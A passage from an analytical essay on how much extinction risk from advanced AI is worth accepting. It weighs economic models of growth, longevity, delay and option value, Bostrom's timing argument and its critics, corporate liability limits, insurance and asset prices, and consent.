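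AI might also increase the number of people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* considers a case in which AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if each additional person counts equally, compared with 30% in Jones's version, but only 8% if each additional person adds less value than the last. A third version, in which value rises with the logarithm of the population, gives 36%. That figure is unreliable because the calculation sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero, so a world that kept its present population forever would count as no better than extinction.

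Jones also notes that his planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual has the same chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

### Benefits that don't require the risk

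Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's paper. It changes the simpler model so that risk builds up over time and consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In one case, the best period for running the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another, the planner no longer wants to start. The 2% growth matters less when AI growth is very fast, because it is then a poor substitute.

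Houlden also tests a six-month pause for safety research. With 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. It is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, it adds 3.27% to the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Planners with a high γ fear extinction most, but the pause isn't worthwhile for them because they would run the AI only briefly, which leaves less risk to reduce. Houlden acknowledged in August 2025 that a separate calculation of the ideal length of a pause had a coding error that missed some worthwhile pauses.

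These results all treat AI as a single technology that is either built or not. Cal Newport objects that most of what customers want doesn't require the dangerous kind of agent. If he is right, the limits on acceptable risk would be lower still, because the planner should compare the dangerous system with the best safe one. If a safe system could deliver 6% growth and half of the new medicines, only the remaining gains would count in favour of taking the risk.

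### Rich people, poor people and invented numbers

Jones points out that richer people should be less willing to gamble with their lives, since life is worth more years of consumption to them. In his example with γ = 2, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best stopping point is 1.57 times average American consumption. Someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for more than 11 years and accept a total risk of about 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't want to start. They can't both get what they want, because everyone faces the same risk of extinction. The calculation assumes that growth raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, which is far from guaranteed.

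Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and with logarithmic utility the results are extremely sensitive to them.

| Growth | Yearly risk | Years of running the AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 7 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 2% | 30 | 45% |

Here the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never runs it if the risk is 2%, but nobody can tell those two risks apart. The results are more stable with a higher γ, because the planner then never accepts much risk for more consumption. This sensitivity to the assumptions makes Jones's paper a poor guide to how much risk to accept, though it does show well which assumptions matter.

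The danger may also come before the growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a few tasks AI can't yet do will hold back everything that depends on them, so rapid growth won't come until AI can do nearly all tasks. But someone using a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system only needs to break one part of it. In the early years, g/δ could therefore be well below 10, and a planner would be taking the risk mostly for gains that come later.

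### How much to spend on reducing the risk

So far the planner could only accept or refuse the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was around 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

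Jones's full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, he finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if they care only about themselves. The figure rises to 29.5% if they also give some weight to a future population the size of today's. Jones then ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions and no weight on future people, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65.1% of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33.1%, generally because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

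These percentages appear to be too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in decades of income. If both are in the same units, 15.8% a year is the right answer for a 10% risk, not a 1% risk. At 1%, purely selfish people would spend nothing unless the spending reduced the risk more effectively than he assumes.

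The corrected result still implies a large sacrifice for anyone who puts the danger at 10%. Growiec and Prettner reach an even larger figure for that risk. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate an immediate 10% risk. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth people would be back to today's consumption in about seven years. The sacrifice therefore amounts to a seven-year delay in getting rich, although the first few years would be miserable.

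Neither calculation depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that this is an advantage, because governments that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. A democracy could hardly adopt such a policy. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

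### What a builder must believe to accept a 10% risk

Suppose a developer thinks building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of extinction but wants to justify building it by its benefits to everyone. Jones's second model shows what else the developer must believe for that argument to work.

If the only benefit is faster growth, a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable at 10% growth only if γ is below about 1.5. Even infinite consumption raises this threshold only to about 1.8. Values of γ this low are reasonable, but they leave little room for error, since Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 and many economists use 2.

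A 10% risk of extinction is much easier to defend if AI also helps people live longer. The table shows how far life expectancy would have to rise from the model's baseline of 100 years to justify the risk, if AI also brought 10% growth.

| Risk of extinction | Life expectancy needed, γ = 2 | Life expectancy needed, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 112 | 120 |
| 25% | 171 | 188 |

Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases could well believe in a 12% increase. A 25% risk, the top of the range Dario Amodei has given for a civilisational catastrophe, would require people to live nearly twice as long. (Some of the catastrophes he has in mind would leave survivors, so less might be enough.)

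The developer must also believe that these extra years of life depend on taking the risk. If slower or safer research would produce the same medicines within a few decades, taking the risk saves only the years of life that people would otherwise lose in the meantime. Accepting a 10% risk also makes sense only if nobody can reduce it first without giving up too much. A developer who thinks another two years of safety work would halve the risk can't justify the full 10% by pointing to the cures, because nearly all of them would still arrive two years later.

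## Irreversible loss and the choice between building now and waiting

A developer who doesn't build advanced AI today could still build it in two or five years. The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. Two arguments, one from gambling and one from economics, explain why permanent losses deserve extra caution. Nick Bostrom replies that deaths during the wait are also permanent.

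### Ruin in repeated bets

A gambler has a 60% chance of doubling whatever she stakes and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything every time. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰ times what she started with, or about 6.2 times. But she has money left only if she wins all ten rounds, which has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of happening, or about 0.6%. The average is high because in that rare case she has 1,024 times her original money.

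In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of a fortune to stake on each bet to make the fortune grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles or loses the stake, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 20% when the chance of winning is 60%.

| Share staked each round | Average fortune after ten rounds (start = 1) | Fortune after six wins and four losses |
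|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 |

The most likely result is six wins in ten bets. With that result, a gambler who stakes 40% of her money on each bet instead of 20% ends up slightly poorer than she began, even though the larger stake raises her average return.

The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone with logarithmic utility, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad. It doesn't prove that staking everything is irrational. Someone who values every dollar equally can consistently stake everything each time, as long as she accepts that she will almost certainly end up with nothing.

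Building AI is in some respects a repeated bet. If each of six new generations of models carried a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 11%. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating the current one. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more time, which prolongs the second danger and doesn't by itself reduce the first. Waiting helps only if people use the time to reduce the risks.

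The Kelly rule is still a poor guide to how much AI to build, because it sets what fraction of one's wealth to bet, and the risk of extinction can't be confined to a fraction of humanity. If a technology might cause only fraud or unemployment, a government can test it in one region first. The greatest danger may also come only once. If the first superintelligence turned out to be safe and then protected people from later ones, humanity would face a single bet, and an argument about long-run growth would barely apply. Ruin would still forfeit every later opportunity, so an estimate of the loss should include those opportunities.

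### Waiting to learn

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. Building it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe but reduce the gain to 90, then waiting and building only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

Now suppose the developer could build immediately and switch the technology off if it proved dangerous, losing only 10. Building now would be worth 80 − 2 = 78, which is better than waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". In this example, option value favours delay only because the loss of 300 can't be undone. The developer must also learn something during the year, because otherwise waiting only reduces the gain.

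In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best for sectors to adopt gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

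In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to stop, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

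When the potential damage is large enough, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm to the sectors that cannot stop using it. And when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a short delay loses little of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero. This reverses the usual argument that a huge gain is a reason to hurry. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, however, faster growth generally favours faster adoption.

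The reasoning behind the 40- and 60-year figures is more informative than the figures themselves. The new technology starts out only as good as the old one, so early adopters take a risk for almost no benefit. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about 18 years, or the faster-growing one for about nine. A new technology that was already much better than the old one would be worth adopting sooner.

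They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how much it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that regulators may learn about harms mainly from real use, which generally favours faster adoption. That's a good objection for harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, which people can notice and correct, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. The absence of serious harm from weak models is also poor evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

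Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how fast a technology can scale up, which regulators adjust as evidence arrives. Scaling slowly now preserves the option of stopping later at a lower level of danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know what a company has learned or how much it stands to gain. This supports a speed limit more than a ban, since regulators can raise the cap if the evidence is favorable.

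### Surgery or Russian roulette

None of these economic models includes people who die because a cure came too late. Those deaths are central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which gives the most detailed case against a long wait. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A healthy person loses nothing by declining to play Russian roulette, whereas a patient with severe heart disease who declines surgery avoids the risk of dying on the operating table, but her heart may fail on any later day.

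Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in something like the patient's position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else now living will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

His calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

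If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40, so even a 1 in 30 chance of success raises the average. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Jones also found that longer lives justify far more risk than wealth does, but he considered halving the death rate, whereas Bostrom divides it by 35.

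### A five-year delay

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life if the death rate is constant. About 12% would die during a five-year wait.

Suppose waiting cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Launching now gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years per person. Waiting gives 0.88 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,174 years using the unrounded value of 0.88, plus nearly five years that people live during the delay.

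| Effect of the delay on the risk | Expected years if launched now | Expected years after a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | 1,260 | 1,178 |
| From 30% to 10% | 980 | 1,117 |

In the first case, launching now would be better even if a delay removed the risk completely, because waiting would then give only about 1,240 years. In the second, waiting lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, which is well worth the lives lost during the delay.

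The first result depends on Bostrom's unrealistic assumption of a constant death rate, which makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. A rate of 2.5% means about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, while the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom mentions come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. The average person can have 40 years left even though few people die soon, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. If about 4% of people die during the five years instead of 12%, waiting gives about 1,282 years and is the better choice in the first case too.

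### How long to wait

In Bostrom's model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the current risk of extinction, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. At a risk of 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is high, because the people who die waiting would have been less likely to survive the launch.

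The table applies his formula to several cases. A fall of 10% a year means a risk of 50% drops to 45% after one year.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

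The longest waits come when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If it progresses very rapidly, it soon does most of what it can, and if it hardly progresses, waiting mostly wastes lives. With a more realistic death rate, all the waits would be longer, but the pattern would be similar.

Discounting also favours waiting. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting can also reverse close decisions about timing. If waiting five years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, Bostrom's figures narrowly favour launching now when future years are not discounted, with 1,120 expected years of life against 1,117. With a 3% discount rate, waiting is better, with 26.6 discounted years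 against 26.0.

If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching now is again the better choice, worth the equivalent of 52 years against 49 for waiting. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34%, even if the life that follows is infinitely good. When the possible gain is that large, the chance of living to receive it matters most, and a well-used delay can raise that chance.

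Bostrom also adjusts for people who value extra years less as their lives get longer. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. He takes a mild curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%. The adjustment makes waiting somewhat more attractive but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

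His more complex models favour moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety work to be unusually productive during that pause, because researchers can study and test the actual system and use it to help them. In one model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is another form of the option-value argument, which works only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

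Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By Bostrom's figures, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 25% risk to below about 21%, or a 10% risk to below about 5.5%. So even a model that counts only people now alive, and overstates how many of them would die, supports a short pause if the pause reduces the risk as much as Amodei thinks it could.

Nobody knows whether waiting would make advanced AI safer. Gan examines the effect of a delay in a scenario based on estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development proceeds at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. If developers first devote all their computing power to safety, then resume development after a delay of no more than a year, the chance can fall to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But if safety research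 is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the danger below the scenario's monthly limit without a longer delay.

A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or that a temporary pause might become permanent. Computing power might also keep accumulating during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. He is least worried about a leading developer using its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a tiny example. A longer wait would be easier if competitors joined in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, though responding favourably is much easier than delaying.

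### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Critics most often complain that Bostrom's paper counts only people who already exist. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström suspects that Bostrom can encourage readers to rush ahead and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one ethical view.

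Bostrom told critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth. He said that it might be one part of a more complicated ethical position, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what a single view implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but a government can give future people less weight than existing citizens without ignoring them.

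Giving even a little weight to future generations greatly lengthens the wait before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. One reader suggested asking what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, a sacrifice most parents would probably consider reasonable. They could then wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%.

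Häggström also argues that the calculation ignores what living people want. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to accept a 20% chance of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1% chance, in return for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but he expects its effects roughly to cancel, because older people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Häggström replies that this still leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born. He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

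Other readers objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, and a person who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is even worse, because the plan at least leaves survivors who could have children.

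Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and it leaves out factors such as fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the plan would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. His reply is fair about the 97% figure, and anyone who quotes it as a safe level of risk is misusing it. The reply is less convincing about the later models, in which launching is still sometimes the better choice at a risk of 20% or 30%.

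The comparison with surgery, like Jones's result about longer lives, assumes that there is no other treatment. Bostrom finds that longer waits would be best if death rates fell before the launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. If people alive today had a 50% chance of reaching 1,400 years by some safer route, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the 97% threshold would drop to 49%.

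### The charge turned on advocates of caution

Under Bostrom's argument, the charge of inconsistency applies to people who ask only whether it would be wildly irresponsible to accept a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. They count the deaths that AI might cause but leave out the deaths it might prevent. Irreversibility doesn't justify the omission, because dying of cancer a year before the cure is irreversible too. If they agree that superintelligence would probably end most disease, and that the lives of existing people matter, they need a reason for leaving out the lives it could save.

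Many advocates of caution have a reason to prefer waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right, Bostrom's inequality also favors waiting, because at a 99% risk, launching gives 14 expected years of life instead of 40. Others count the gain but think the loss of all future generations outweighs it, or expect the same cures to arrive by a safer route.

Someone who wants a five-year pause can also count the deaths that would occur during it. At the present rate, about 310 million people would die, and a successful superintelligence might have saved most of them. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save, on average, 400 million of the people alive today. On these figures, the pause is worthwhile even without counting future generations, but it wouldn't be if the risk fell only from 10% to 8%.

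A permanent ban is much harder to defend by appealing to the life expectancy of people alive today, because the deaths continue every year while the ban avoids the danger only once. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10% and expects no other route to much longer lives needs another reason for a ban, such as the interests of future generations or people's right to refuse the gamble.

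## Who receives the gains and who bears the losses

The calculations about growth, cures and delay treat everyone's gains and losses as if a single planner received them all. The people who decide whether to build advanced AI receive some of the gains but would bear only a small part of a catastrophe, so they can weigh their own gains and losses consistently and still neglect the harm to everyone else.

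### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion can build an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Courts can't make the company pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, while society's is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. If the company expects to earn $20 billion from the system, it will conclude that building it is well worth the risk. The company gives the catastrophe its full 1% probability but counts only the loss of its own assets, which are a thousandth of the possible harm.

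Lawyers call people judgment proof if they can't pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this weakens people's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an AI company could halve the risk of a catastrophe by spending $10 billion on safety. Society's expected loss would fall by $500 billion, but the company's would fall by only $500 million because it couldn't pay for most of the harm. A company that cared only about profit would therefore refuse to spend the money, even though the benefit to society would be fifty times the cost.

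Limited liability protects the company's owners further. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the people the company harms can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings.

| Who | Most they can lose in money | Expected loss at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with $1 million invested | $1 million | $10,000 |
| The company | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Society | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |

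Executives and shareholders would die in an extinction like everyone else, but this gives them less reason for care than one might expect. US government agencies value a life at $10 million, and at that value a 1% chance of death costs an executive $100,000. If he valued his life at a hundred times as much, it would cost him $10 million. An executive whose shares might rise by $1 billion could count the risk of his own death in full and still go ahead. The other eight billion deaths enter the calculation only if he cares about them. Many AI executives say they do, and may well mean it, but their financial incentives don't require them to care.

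The company doesn't keep all the gains either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their innovations create, and the rest goes mostly to customers. If the company in the example keeps 2% of the gains and bears 0.1% of the losses, it will want to build even when society's expected loss is almost 20 times its expected gain. Yet liability can make the same company too cautious about smaller harms. It has to pay in full for a defect in medical software that does $1 billion of damage, but it still keeps only 2% of the gains, so it may hold back a product that would do far more good than harm.

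### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a company take account of harm larger than its own assets if the insurer charges more when the danger is greater. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers have been pulling back from AI risks much smaller than a catastrophe. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. AI developers can buy some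 cover, but not enough. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with one developer's policy disagreed about its size but agreed that it fell far short of what a series of multibillion-dollar claims could cost.

Kevin Kalinich, who works on these risks at the insurance broker Aon, explained in the same report that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and one flaw could affect them all at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. LawAI, a research institute, explains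 that insurers need more capital to cover volatile losses, and that capital is scarce.

Insurers also have little to base a price on. EconoFact notes that records of past AI harms will often be a weak guide to the most important future ones, because the technology changes quickly and nobody collects the data in a standard form. Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. It adds that even then underwriters could price a customer's risk but lacked the means of verification needed to make customers reduce it. It recommends that the US government start by collecting reports of AI incidents, as it already does for aviation.

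If insurers won't cover the harm, victims or taxpayers will pay for whatever exceeds the company's own assets. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. Job losses and rogue agents appear there as possible expenses for the company. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and writes that people have borne these harms "mostly without consent or return". He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

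He is right about the omission, though a prospectus is meant to warn investors, and Anthropic's does so at unusual length. His proposal would be more useful for the harms in his register, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagging people, than for extinction, which a company couldn't report and then reduce in later years. Publishing the harms also wouldn't by itself make the company pay for them.

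### Why share prices reveal little about extinction

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record, and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Investors would have had little reason to lower the price even if they had fully believed the warning about existential risk, so the valuation doesn't show that they disbelieved it.

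Suppose an investor is choosing between an AI share and a government bond, and would sell either one in ten years. She then comes to believe there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then. Each investment is now worth about 10% less to her, so she has no reason to swap one for the other. She could bet against the share by borrowing it, selling it and planning to buy it back at a lower price, but if everyone dies, she won't be alive to profit.

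Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, state this formally. If assets A and B pay out on the same future date, then

price of A / price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] / E[M × B | M > 0]

Here E is the expected value and M is how much investors value an extra dollar on that date. M is zero if everyone is dead, and would also be zero in a world so abundant that nobody needed money. Neither outcome contributes to the formula, so the relative prices of two such assets don't depend on the chance of either.

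Extinction risk can affect AI shares indirectly, because the same AI that might kill everyone might otherwise have made its owners rich. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares partly as protection in case AI takes their jobs. A higher chance of extinction makes this protection less valuable, which narrows the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares. (AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says another of its results is wrong as stated, but this one is easy to check.) But a lower chance of successful AI has the same effect. An investor who sees a 20% chance of powerful AI, and expects half of those cases to end in extinction, should give AI shares the same price relative to bonds as someone who sees an 11% chance and no risk of extinction.

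Professional investors don't seem to spend much time on whether an AI company might end civilisation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, told Axios that the subject doesn't usually come up in meetings (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about something like the faulty update that wiped out much of the value of the software company CrowdStrike, which is a sensible priority for someone managing a portfolio.

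People who can't profit from predicting extinction can still spend their money before it happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore suggest looking at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save, and lenders become scarce. If people expect to be very rich soon, they also have less reason to save. The simplest version of the relationship is

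r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (which rises with their chance of dying), g is economic growth and γ is the curvature of utility. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Interest rates might show whether investors expect AI to have enormous effects, but they can hardly show whether investors expect those effects to be good or bad. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated that one set of forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real interest rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, assuming a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction. Raising that chance from 0% to 100% increased the estimated rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They took this as a sign that either investors did not expect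 transformative AI soon, whether good or bad, or the market was badly wrong.

Later evidence makes bond yields harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The declines lasted about six weeks and were concentrated around the releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress. In the simplest model, this would mean that each release lowered either expected growth or the probability of an extreme outcome, which seems an odd response to good news about AI. Other explanations are possible, such as a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero.

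A reader of the 2022 calculation raised the more basic doubt that prices combine traders' judgements, so they can't reflect a probability of transformative AI if hardly any traders have one in mind. Sarma's answer suggests that this may still be largely true of the probability of extinction. In any case, Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation is good evidence that investors expect profits, but almost no evidence about whether the technology is safe.

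### Imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it

Anthropic's shareholders bought their shares after receiving a long warning about the risks. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that the rest of the world had no say. Buying shares gives investors part of the gains but doesn't protect them or anyone else from the losses. Many people didn't even know the risk was being debated. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, when millions learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

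On the day of the share sale, Amodei told CNBC that AI development was like a car that used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now do 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at only 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model properly. The analogy is a reasonable way to explain a compromise between safety and speed, but people who never asked to be exposed to the risks might wonder why the company alone chooses the speed.

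In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The simplest alternative, forbidding any risk imposed without consent, is one hardly anyone can accept, because it would rule out driving a car past a pedestrian or flying a plane over a town. Road traffic more or less meets Hansson's condition, since most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads. AI development fits less well, because a few companies expose eight billion people to a risk that those people can't impose in return, and nobody has guaranteed them a share of the benefits.

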